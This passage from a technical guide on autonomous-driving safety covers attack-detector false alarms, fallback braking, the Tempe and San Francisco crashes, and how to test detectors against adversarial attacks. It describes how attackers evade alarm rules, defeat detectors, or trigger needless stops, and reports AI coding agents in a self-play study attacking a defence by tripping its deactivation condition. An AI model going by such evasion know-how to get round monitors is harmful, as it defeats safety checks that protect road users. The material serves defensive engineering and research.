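Catching every collision would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 0.17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 58% to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms correct, but at ten cycles a second the car would still get 36 false alarms an hour.

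### Several alarms in a row

Engineers often reduce false alarms by making the car respond only after several alarms in a row. How much this helps depends on whether errors in successive cycles are independent. Let p be the false alarm rate, r the probability that a false alarm continues into the next cycle, and k the number of alarms required. The car then responds falsely

36,000 × p(1 − r) × r^(k−1)

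times an hour, counting each unbroken run of alarms once. With independent errors, r is the same as p. The table uses p = 5% and compares this case with r = 90%, where a false alarm lasts one second on average.

| Alarms required in a row | Distance travelled while waiting | False responses per hour, independent errors | False responses per hour, r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1,710 | 180 |
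| 3 | 3 m | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 6 m | 0.01 | 118 |
| 10 | 13.5 m | Practically none | 70 |

Real detectors are probably closer to the last column. The car moves only 1.5 m between cycles and the camera images hardly change, so a ladder in the road that looks unfamiliar in one cycle looks just as unfamiliar in the next. Waiting removes brief glitches, such as a single corrupted image. For errors that last, requiring alarms from two different signals helps more. Instead of using the formula, the engineer can also count false responses on recordings of harmless drives.

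An attacker who knows that the rule requires three alarms in a row can avoid triggering it. Sahu and colleagues cut a driving model's score from 100 to 36 by blurring one image in eleven, which would probably never set off three alarms in a row. Three alarms within the last 30 cycles would be a better trigger, since blurring every eleventh image can produce three alarms in 23 cycles. However, if each harmless cycle has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, any 30 harmless cycles have a 19% chance of meeting this condition, so the detector itself has to be more accurate.

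### The cost of waiting

A car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during a half-second wait. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s², it then needs another 15² / (2 × 4) ≈ 28.1 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle is in the lane 30 m ahead, a car that brakes at once stops 1.9 m short of it, while one that waits half a second needs 35.6 m and hits it at 6.7 m/s.

With firm braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 m and can afford a total delay of

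(30 − 18.75) / 15 = 0.75 seconds.

That time has to cover detecting the obstacle, checking the trajectory, operating the switch and building up brake pressure. If these steps together take 0.4 seconds, the car can wait at most three more cycles.

Slowing slightly at the first sign of trouble gives the detector time to confirm it. At 13.6 m/s, the car can wait half a second, brake at 4 m/s² and still stop within 30 m.

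### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber had built a delay into the car's emergency braking.

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 20 m/s with a safety driver at the wheel. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

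The software then suppressed braking for one second, as it did whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down, towards her phone, until about a second before the impact.

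After the delay, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard in that case, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 17 m/s.

By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been around 14 or 15 m/s. The one-second delay was only part of the problem, and the late recognition probably mattered more. According to Uber, its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The revised software keeps an object's movement history when the label changes. The old software discarded that history, and an alarm counter that returns to zero after one quiet cycle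 would have a similar weakness.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

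After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking cannot prevent a collision. The example car should do the same.

### Responses that match the evidence

Waiting for more alarms makes most sense when the next step is drastic. The example car can begin with a mild response that does little harm if the alarm is false, and respond more strongly as evidence accumulates. The thresholds below are illustrative.

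| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Three attack alarms within 3 seconds | Slow gently to 13.6 m/s | A few seconds |
| Alarms continue for another second | Widen the gap to the van to 40 m | Other drivers may pull into the gap |
| Two different signals raise alarms | The fallback takes over and drives slowly to a stopping place | The trip ends early |
| The checker rejects the trajectory | The fallback brakes immediately | A jolt, or a stop in the lane |

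The fallback should take over the first time the checker rejects a trajectory. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for one cycle and the planner's next trajectory passes, the car has lost 0.4 m/s. If it waits a cycle for a second rejection, the car travels another 1.5 m before braking, which may be all the room there is. An alarm from the attack detector is different because it doesn't necessarily mean that anything is in the way.

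A poor detector is unusable even if the car responds only mildly to each alarm. With 1,800 false alarms an hour, the car would drive slowly nearly all the time, and other drivers would keep cutting in.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* gives some support for intervening early. Its monitor predicts whether the car will remain safe and can still complete its route, and it replaces commands that would prevent either. When it looked one step ahead, it intervened about 17 times per run, and 52% of missions succeeded. Looking four steps ahead, it intervened about 5 times, and 72% succeeded. The longer view also made it reject more good commands in runs without faults, 8% instead of 1%. (At eight steps the figure was only 2%, so these rates are rather noisy.)

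### What the fallback needs

In that study's main comparison, the monitor raised mission success from 44% to 73%. The fallback had taken over in all 30 runs that still failed. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of these failures, and missing or late detection contributed to 9. The fallback could do little more than follow the lane and slow down, so a more capable one might have helped more than a better monitor.

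The handover can easily get less attention than detection. Moller and colleagues, for example, left it to future work to complete their safeguard's logic and test it in a vehicle.

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, worked out the handover in detail. Their car has a main channel and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors and its own network. Depending on what has failed, the car enters one of four modes:

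- **Detour.** The safety channel has a fault, so the main channel drives to the nearest repair shop.
- **Comfort stop.** The main channel has a fault, so the safety channel pulls over smoothly using only its own sensors.
- **Safe stop.** The main channel can no longer serve even as a backup. The safety channel cuts the power to the main control computer, then pulls over quickly or stops in the lane.
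- **Emergency stop.** Neither channel can carry out a planned stop any more, so a remaining controller brakes blindly.

Cutting power to a faulty computer stops it from sending commands that compete with the fallback's. This is one way to settle which commands take priority, a question Volvo and Uber had left open.

Fu and colleagues modelled each component as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then checked all possible combinations, more than a billion, against five requirements, including that exactly one working component is always in control. An earlier version failed when, after more than ten days of computing, the program found a case in which fault reports filled the main network and blocked the command to start a detour. The same model had passed when the network could hold one or two messages at once, and failed only when it could hold three. A flood of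 alarms could also block a handover in the example car, so the command to switch should have its own line.

The proof covers the switching logic but not the driving. It assumes that the car detects every fault, that switching takes no time, and that the car is safe as soon as it enters one of the last two modes. It therefore can't show that a real detector will raise the alarm or that the car will stop in a safe place. The detour mode is also unsuitable for a learned planner, because if the checker isn't working, nothing would catch the planner's mistakes on the way to the repair shop. The example car should therefore stop soon instead.

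The example car's fallback prepares a stop in the car's lane in every cycle, so that a manoeuvre is ready when the alarm comes. It could also prepare a pull-over. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) studies two such manoeuvres for a car with a severe fault, such as failed power steering. The car either starts braking in its lane or moves to the hard shoulder before braking.

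Lodder and colleagues' controller brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², so the example car would need 32 m to stop, or 77 m if it first took 3 seconds to change lanes. Leaving the lane first disrupts the traffic behind less, but city streets rarely have 77 m of free kerb. The path they used also does not yet adapt to other traffic. The example car's fallback should therefore always be ready to stop in the lane, and should pull over only when its own sensors show that there is room.

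### Giving control back

If the planner gets control back as soon as its trajectory passes the checker, control may switch between the planner and the fallback several times a second. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by requiring a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away. For the example car, whose smallest safe gap is 25.7 m at 15 m/s, the fallback might take over at 26.7 m and give control back at 28.7 m. A measurement error of a few centimetres would then not make control switch back and forth.

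Eberhart and colleagues also propose two ways to make sure the switching ends. One is to count the switches and leave the fallback in control after a set number. The other is to use a timer, which requires the fallback to drive for a minimum time before it hands back control each time, and leaves it in control after a final deadline.

They applied this to a car that has to cross several lanes and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder. The first of two fallbacks provably reaches that point if the other vehicles hold their speed. If one of them changes speed, the second fallback takes over and only keeps a safe distance. This arrangement is like Simplex with an extra layer. In one simulation, another vehicle braked while the car was speeding up to merge. The second fallback braked in the lane, then returned control to the first, which completed the merge and reached the stopping point. None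 of the simulations ended in a collision, but the proof assumes that no other vehicle hits the car from behind.

A return rule based on distance is suitable after the checker has rejected a bad plan, because a larger gap removes the danger. After an attack alarm, however, the example car should leave the fallback in control for the rest of the trip or until a person has examined the recordings, because a camera feed that someone has tampered with is as untrustworthy at 40 m as at 25 m.

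### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

A delay of about half a second mattered here too. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car's collision check predicted the collision 0.41 seconds before impact, and the braking command came 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 8.3 m/s, ran over her and stopped.

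About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that the pedestrian was under the car. The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s. According to the investigation, it might have continued for up to 30 m if the software had not detected a wheel slipping and stopped it. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this was a performance limit of the fallback.

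According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car chose between staying put and pulling over based on the type of collision, including where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Misclassifying a collision could therefore lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, far too rarely for ordinary test driving to reveal it. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with its software update. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) after Cruise had gone out of business.

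Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged designers to clear the lane quickly. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. In this case the wait would have been short, since remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact. Waiting can be dangerous if, for instance, the car is standing on a railway crossing. Even so, after any detected impact, the example car's fallback should hold the brakes until a person has looked at the images.

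### Why stopping can be dangerous

In Tempe the car braked too little and too late, while in San Francisco it had already stopped and should have stayed there. Braking hard for no reason can also cause a crash. Suppose a driver follows the example car at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the example car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 13.1 m and stops in time. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 22.5 m and hits the car at a relative speed of 9 m/s.

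Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes a similar hazard in 1,194 cars, which could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, but disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Uber's worry about false alarms was also reasonable, though its remedy was not. In 25 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

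An attacker can trigger a fallback stop on purpose. This may take only a few roadside objects or a false echo, which is much less preparation than making a planner drive into a van. The attacker can also choose where the car stops, such as the exit of a bend where following drivers see it late. A more sensitive detector is easier to trigger. An attacker could also exploit the rule about holding still after an impact by bumping the car lightly to immobilise it.

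To limit what such an attacker can achieve, the engineer should never let an alarm from the attack detector alone cause hard braking. Someone who can only alter camera images can then, at most, slow the car and end the trip early. The fallback should brake at 4 m/s² where there is room, and at 6 m/s² only for obstacles that its own sensors detect. A false echo in the radar or laser data can still trigger a hard stop, because the checker has no other measurements of the gap.

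## Testing the detector against attacks

The alarm thresholds of the example car are guesses until someone measures how often the detector raises an alarm in harmless traffic and how often it misses an attack. Both rates depend heavily on the test cases. A detector tested only on the attacks that inspired it will almost always score well, so the engineer should decide what to claim about the detector and which cases to test before anyone sees a score.

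### The claim and the threat model

For the example car, the claim could be:

*In city traffic at up to 15 m/s, when an attacker hides the vehicle ahead from the cameras with a printed pattern or an altered feed, the detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks. In harmless traffic it causes at most one false response in 10 hours.*

False responses here include the mildest response, slowing to 13.6 m/s, and misses include any alarm that comes too late for the car to stop.

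The threat model also includes what the attacker can access and knows. If the claim holds only for attackers who don't know the detector exists, the engineer has to state that in the claim, which most people would then find much less interesting.

### Harmless drives with rare scenes

The harmless drives should include genuine scenes that look like attacks, such as low sun, heavy spray, a ladder in the road, or a van with a photograph of a street on its doors. Suppose such scenes make up 1% of driving time and cause 20 false responses an hour, while the other 99% causes 0.05 an hour. The overall rate is

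0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25 an hour,

five times the rate that ordinary drives alone would suggest.

Deliberately collecting rare scenes makes them more common in the test set than on the road, so the engineer has to weight the results by how often each kind of scene occurs in traffic. Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT on up to 500 scenes of each nuPlan type, 19,685 in total. This keeps common types from dominating the results, but the unweighted false alarm rate on such a set is not the rate a car would have in traffic.

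### Attack families, some of them held back

Developers should keep whole families of attacks out of the training data and use them only for testing. A family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, such as all patterns printed on vehicles. If developers train the detector on 500 printed patterns and test it on 500 others, it has already learned what printed patterns look like, so the test doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of attack.

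The developers of the example car might build the detector using printed patterns and blurred images. A separate team would withhold three attack families for testing: ghost objects in the camera feed, slow shifts in the car's reported position, and hostile traffic like that generated by Nie and colleagues. Once the developers use results from a withheld family to improve the detector, that family becomes development data, and the next release needs to be tested on a new one.

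Detection rates can fall sharply from one family of attacks to another. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share their sensor data with each other. CAD, an existing defence, caught 14% to 73% of attacks aimed at perception. It caught only 5% to 13% of attacks that moved a vehicle's apparent position over three frames to make the victim forecast a wrong path. Each shift was so small that the false position stayed within the space the vehicle already occupied.

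The engineer also has to check that each attack is strong against the car being tested. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks on openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and on a stop sign detector. Auto-PGD, which refines an altered image in many steps, changed openpilot's estimate of the distance to a vehicle less than 20 m away by 34 m on average, while random noise changed it by 0.3 m. Random noise was the stronger attack on the stop sign detector, cutting its accuracy score to 70%, compared with 95% under Auto-PGD. An engineer who had used only Auto-PGD because of its reputation would have concluded that the sign detector was robust.

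### Four versions of the car

Every scene then runs in closed loop with four versions of the car: the planner alone, with the checker, with the detector, and with both. The three protected versions use the same fallback. Each version drives each scene several times with the attack and several times without it, because simulators contain some randomness. Sahu and colleagues point out that a slight change in one control command can alter the rest of a drive, including what other road users do.

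*REDriver* (2024) reports running the driving system Apollo 100 times per scene, with and without a component that corrects plans that would break a traffic law. The scenes were already known to make Apollo break the law. This is a sensible way to measure how much the component helps, but it doesn't show how often Apollo needs help.

Testing a defence without an attack shows any harm the defence itself does. In the openpilot tests, randomly resizing and padding the images cut the 34 m error to 5 m. But for vehicles 60 to 80 m away, the same defence introduced an error of more than 20 m in the opposite direction, even when the only disturbance was random noise that had barely affected openpilot without the defence.

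Runs with an attack and no defence show whether the attack works at all. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included such runs in tests of a simulated walking robot. With both attack and defence active, the robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 runs (21%). But a quarter of the attacks failed to stop the robot even when it had no defence. Excluding those attacks, the defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs (12%).

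The table shows what the results for the example car might look like. All numbers are invented.

| Version | Collisions in 300 attacked runs | Needless stops in 300 attacked runs | Needless stops in 30 harmless hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 120 | 15 | 3 |
| With checker | 6 | 40 | 9 |
| With detector | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| With both | 4 | 48 | 11 |

Adding the detector to the planner alone prevents 75 collisions, but adding it to a car that already has a checker prevents only 2 more, which could easily be chance, and causes 8 more needless stops under attack. So small a benefit would not be surprising if the attack pattern deceives only the cameras and not the checker's own sensors. The test should therefore also include attacks that deceive those sensors or send the car the wrong way, and a count of diversions.

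### Warning time

A detector that raises an alarm in every attacked run is still useless if the alarms come too late. The engineer should therefore measure the time from the alarm to the last moment when braking would still prevent the collision.

If an attack hides a stationary vehicle 30 m ahead, the example car has 0.75 seconds before it must brake at 6 m/s². If handing over to the fallback and applying the brakes take 0.2 seconds in total, the detector has 0.55 seconds, enough for five complete planning cycles, and must raise the alarm before the car is closer than 21.75 m. An alarm at 27 m leaves 0.35 seconds to spare, and an alarm at 21 m counts as a miss. The test report should give the shortest warning times as well as the average, because an average of one second can include runs with no warning.

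In a simulator, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (*WIP*) put a pattern on the road that made a lane-centring system drift more than 1 m sideways, into the opposite lane. The system's confidence in the lane lines fell sharply before the car reached the pattern and before it began to drift, so the drop could serve as an early warning. On an ordinary road, or with a pattern too weak to work, the confidence hardly changed. The researchers did not test an attacker who tries to keep the confidence high.

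### Why replayed recordings mislead

Replaying recorded drives takes much less computation than running a simulator in closed loop, but the recorded car follows its original path whatever the planner or the detector does. If a blurred image makes the planner swerve, the next recorded image still shows the middle of the lane, so the detector never receives the unusual views that follow a swerve. The engineer also can't measure warning time, because the collision never happens. Guan and colleagues add that recorded road users do not react to the car, and that comparing a plan with the human driver's path penalises good plans that differ from it.

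*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores from tests on recordings and from closed-loop tests. Across seven driving models, the rank correlation between path error on recordings and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better driving score. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest path error and the second-worst driving score.

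The NAVSIM score, which also counts collisions and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Its collision component alone reached only 0.45. This is weaker evidence against recorded collision tests than it seems, because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component and the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop, mostly because it drove too cautiously. A single driving score combines these effects, which is a good reason to count collisions and needless stops separately.

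*iPad* (2025) tested 20 training stages of a planner and found that stages with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in closed loop. It suggests that this may be because the recorded traffic did not react. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports a weaker but positive link for vision-language models. The correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for tests of basic perception and 0.42 for tests of reasoning.

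Recordings are still useful for counting false alarms. The detector does not affect the drive until it raises its first alarm, so up to that point a recording of harmless traffic works as well as a live drive. Recordings also include real dirt, glare and rain.

### Ordinary accuracy and robustness

A planner that performs well in normal traffic can still be easy to attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three small planners on data from real junctions in Ingolstadt and ran them live in an Audi Q8, without letting them control it. Each planner received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Without an attack, all three were about equally accurate, with average errors of 5 to 7 cm.

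The attacker could change each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05. An attack calculated in one step produced errors of 1.9 to 3.0 m at the end of the trajectory, and one calculated in ten steps produced errors of 5.3 to 8.0 m. At one junction, the simplest planner ended up 8.0 m off and a transformer 5.4 m off. At another, the transformer did worse, with an error of 6.8 m compared with 5.3 m for the simplest planner. An engineer could not have determined which planner to trust from accuracy in normal driving or from an attack at a single junction.

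Many of the wrong trajectories were also smooth, so a checker that tested only steering and acceleration limits might have accepted them.

The test favored the attacker, who had full access to the networks and could even alter the flags that mark whether a road user exists. The planners also never steered the car, so the study does not show whether the car would have left the road or corrected itself in the next planning cycle.

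### Attackers who know the detector

Many defences for image recognition worked until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts the main cases. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images, and every one failed against attacks designed around what it measured. Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven of them made attacks harder to calculate without removing the weakness, and failed against attacks designed for them. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more.

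Because so many defences have failed, *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a new detector for altered images, states that such detectors must be tested against attacks designed with the detector in mind. The defences that still work have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that training a model on altered images remains effective but lowers its accuracy on normal images and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

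Some defences do hold up, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-examined defences against patterns that hide objects from a detector. Informed attackers easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up almost unchanged. The paper found that defences tend to last longer if they involve randomness or look for properties that all effective patterns share. An attacker who removes a shared property also weakens the attack.

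By the same logic, the comparison of cameras with radar may be the most durable signal on the example car. If a pattern hides the van from the cameras, their readings no longer match the radar's. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must leave the van visible or deceive the radar too. This is only an argument, and testers who know how the detector works should try to disprove it.

Testers who attack the detector should know how it works, what its threshold is and which rule turns alarms into responses, and they should be free to change their approach after each result. Their goal is to cause harm without setting off an alarm, or to make the detector stop the car when nothing is wrong. When Benaharon and colleagues had AI coding agents write attacks and defences against each other over eight rounds, the attackers began targeting the defence itself, for example by triggering the condition that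 deactivated it.

Failing to find an attack is meaningful only if the testers tried hard. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists flaws that weaken an attack and make a defence look strong, such as too few refinement steps or the wrong goal. Testers should therefore report how much time and computing power they had, and show that their attack method works on the planner without the detector.

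### What 300 runs without a miss prove

Suppose the detector misses none of 300 independent attacked runs. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

For m = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A detector that misses 1% of attacks or more would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the exact limit:

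m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the detector misses no attacks in 300 runs, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. After n runs without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If the detector misses one attack, the engineer needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% claim.

The same pattern applies to false responses. To support a limit of one false response in 10 hours, the car must complete about 30 hours of representative harmless driving without any.

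The limit assumes that the runs are independent, but simulated runs often aren't. Suppose the 300 runs use 10 printed patterns, each in 30 streets, and detection depends almost entirely on the pattern rather than the street. The test is then equivalent to about 10 independent trials, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The result also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test. If the 300 runs consist of 60 from each of five attack families, the limit for any one family is about 4.9%. Attackers will prefer the family that works best, so a claim of 1% for each family requires 300 runs for each.

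The test contains no runs of a new kind of attack, so the miss rate for that kind could be anything up to 100%, and more runs of the old kinds do not narrow the range. The formula also does not apply to informed testers, because they build each attempt on the last and search for the worst case instead of drawing cases at random. Their testing measures how much effort it took to defeat the detector, or how much effort they made before giving up.

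### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can make a detector look better than it is for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Sahu and colleagues ran the CARLA simulator in a mode that waits for the car's software before computing the next time step. This makes results easier to compare, but a detector that needs half a second per check appears as fast as one that needs a millisecond. Simulated cameras may also lack the dirt and glare that weaken a printed attack pattern or trigger a false alarm.

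Several tests close part of the gap:

- **Hardware in the loop.** The car's real computers receive simulated sensor data in real time, which exposes delays. Moller and colleagues plan such tests for their checker.
- **Fault injection.** The engineer deliberately freezes a camera image, delays a message by 0.3 seconds or cuts the power to the planner's computer, and measures whether the fallback takes over in time. This tests the route from the alarm to the brakes, but a frozen image is a much cruder disturbance than an attack that someone has optimised.
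- **Silent running in traffic.** The detector runs in a real car without influencing it, as the planners did in the Audi. This yields real false alarms but no attacks.
- **Track tests.** The car approaches a soft dummy vehicle that carries a printed pattern.

Track tests are slow and expensive. Thirty runs without a miss only put an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate, so they can't support the 1% claim by themselves. Track tests are better used to check the simulator. The engineer repeats the same 30 approaches in simulation and compares the distance at which each alarm came. If the simulated alarms come much earlier than the real ones, the 300 simulated runs are poor evidence of how the detector will perform on the road.

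### Signs of a weak evaluation

An assessor who has only a published paper or a supplier's report can look for four warning signs. The table shows whether each one appears in AD² and REDOUBT.

| Warning sign | AD² | REDOUBT |
|---|---|---|
| The detector trained on the attacks in the test | Yes, on the same three | No attacks in the test at all, though it did face scene types absent from training |
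| No false alarm rate | Reported as zero, on 1,780 harmless samples | Reported for each part, but not for the complete system |
| No closed loop | The attacks ran in closed loop, but the detector was scored on recorded images | The planners drove in closed loop, but the alarms did not affect the driving |
| No informed attacker | None | None |

The absence of false alarms in AD²'s 1,780 samples is only limited evidence that false alarms would be rare in use. If the samples were independent, the 300-run formula puts the rate below 0.17%, which still allows up to about 60 false alarms an hour at ten checks a second. The samples were also taken one second apart on a single simulated route, so they cover at most half an hour of driving.

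Sahu and colleagues could usefully train the detector on two of the three attacks and test it on the third, using the data they already have. It is hard to predict whether the detector would recognise the third attack, since the anomaly tests in the same study, which were not trained on any attack, detected only the blur.

REDOUBT's evaluation is stronger on closed-loop driving and unfamiliar scenes, but these test it as a safety monitor. Wang and colleagues never presented it as an attack detector, so it would be unfair to call these a failed test of one. An engineer who wants to use REDOUBT to detect attacks has to start by testing it against them, and a pattern that hides the van would be a sensible first attack.

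## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Most of the example car's driving will involve no attack, so an assessor also has to judge whether the planner, checker and fallback together are safe enough in ordinary traffic. A company that builds the car first and then relies on driving alone to show that injuries are rare enough would need a large fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap".

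Their formula for failures over time shows how many:

estimated rate = (failures + 1) / hours driven

In one of their examples, 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure give an estimate of one failure in 2,000 hours. Suppose the limit for the complete car is one severe injury in 10 million hours, the same order of magnitude as the limit in BMW's worked example. A test fleet would then have to drive 10 million hours without a severe injury. This would take a thousand cars nearly three years at ten hours a day, and testers would have to ask whether the earlier hours still counted each time the planner changed.

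Testing the parts separately seems to require much less testing overall. If the planner gets into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the checker and fallback fail to prevent a crash in one of every 10,000 such situations, the car crashes once in 10 million hours. A few thousand hours of driving and some tens of thousands of simulated situations could support both figures. As with BMW's vote among three sensors, though, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the parts do not tend to fail together, and testers have to measure whether they do.

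### How BMW models dependence

For each dangerous scenario, such as a stopped car partly blocking the lane, Werling and colleagues draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. Rain, for example, has arrows to the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and to the road's grip, because it reduces both.

Leaving out those arrows can have a large effect. The example car needs 19 m to stop on a dry road and about 23 m on a wet one, ignoring delays. If it detects a stationary vehicle between 19 and 23 m away, it can stop only if the road is dry. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and detection is this late in 2% of encounters in rain but only 0.1% in dry weather (all invented numbers). Late detection occurs in 0.29% of encounters overall. Treating it as independent of the road surface gives a crash probability of 0.1 ×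 0.29% = 0.029%. The true figure is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, about seven times as high.

The diagram also reduces the amount of data needed. For four quantities in which x₁ and x₂ influence x₃, and x₂ and x₃ influence x₄, the joint distribution is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = f(x₁) f(x₂) f(x₃ | x₁, x₂) f(x₄ | x₂, x₃)

Engineers can estimate each factor on the right from its own dataset. Data from customers' cars can show how fast people drive past blocked lanes, while test-track runs show how far away the new sensors detect an obstacle.

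Experts propose possible causes, and experiments show which ones matter. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on detection distance and four candidate causes: the obstacle's sideways offset, its angle, the car's speed and rain. Changing one cause at a time over 100 runs revealed only the effects of offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times each (96 runs) also showed that the angle matters and that its effect depends on speed. A cause that weakly affects several sensors should stay in the model, because it can make them fail together.

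Some arrows are still based on expert judgement, and every missing arrow is an assumption of independence. An assessor should therefore spend as much time on the missing arrows as on the ones drawn.

### From the model to a risk estimate

With the network complete, a computer can simulate the blocked lane many times. In each run it draws the type of obstacle (a car in 72% of cases, otherwise a lorry), its position, the speed of the self-driving car, the three sensors' detection distances and an error in braking. The car brakes once two of the three sensors find the distance too short. If it has d metres left when braking takes effect and decelerates at a, it hits the obstacle at

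v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

where v₀ is its initial speed. If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

Suppose the example car approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s and its sensors respond at 22 m, 18 m and 12 m. The second response, at 18 m, triggers the brakes. A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 4.5 m and a braking error another 0.5 m, which leaves 13 m. If the car decelerates at 7 m/s², as BMW assumes, it hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. A model based on accident data then converts the impact speed and the masses of the vehicles into a probability of injury.

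Over 100,000 runs, the average probability of severe injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The car meets a blocked lane 0.02 times an hour, so the estimated rate is

0.02 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour.

This one scenario exceeded the budget for all scenarios combined, so BMW limited speed relative to the next lane. The simulation also indicated that more accurate braking control would have made little difference. Road testing alone would have taken much longer to reveal either result.

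The published margin of error, about a fifth of the estimate, covers only the randomness of the simulation. More runs would shrink it, but they would not correct errors from a missing cause or a poor injury model. Comparing the simulation with reality is the better test, and Werling and colleagues recommend repeating some of the simulated cases with the actual vehicle. They also recommend keeping validation data separate from development data and restricting developers' access to it, since even indirect knowledge of the test can influence the design.

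### Scoring the checker's past decisions

Logs from cars on the road can show how well the checker performs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how to score such a log. Each time the checker runs, it either allows the planner's trajectory or intervenes. The log should record each decision with the software version, the checker's inputs and the driving conditions. An analyst then determines the correct decision by a rule fixed in advance, such as "intervene if following the trajectory would break the safety condition".

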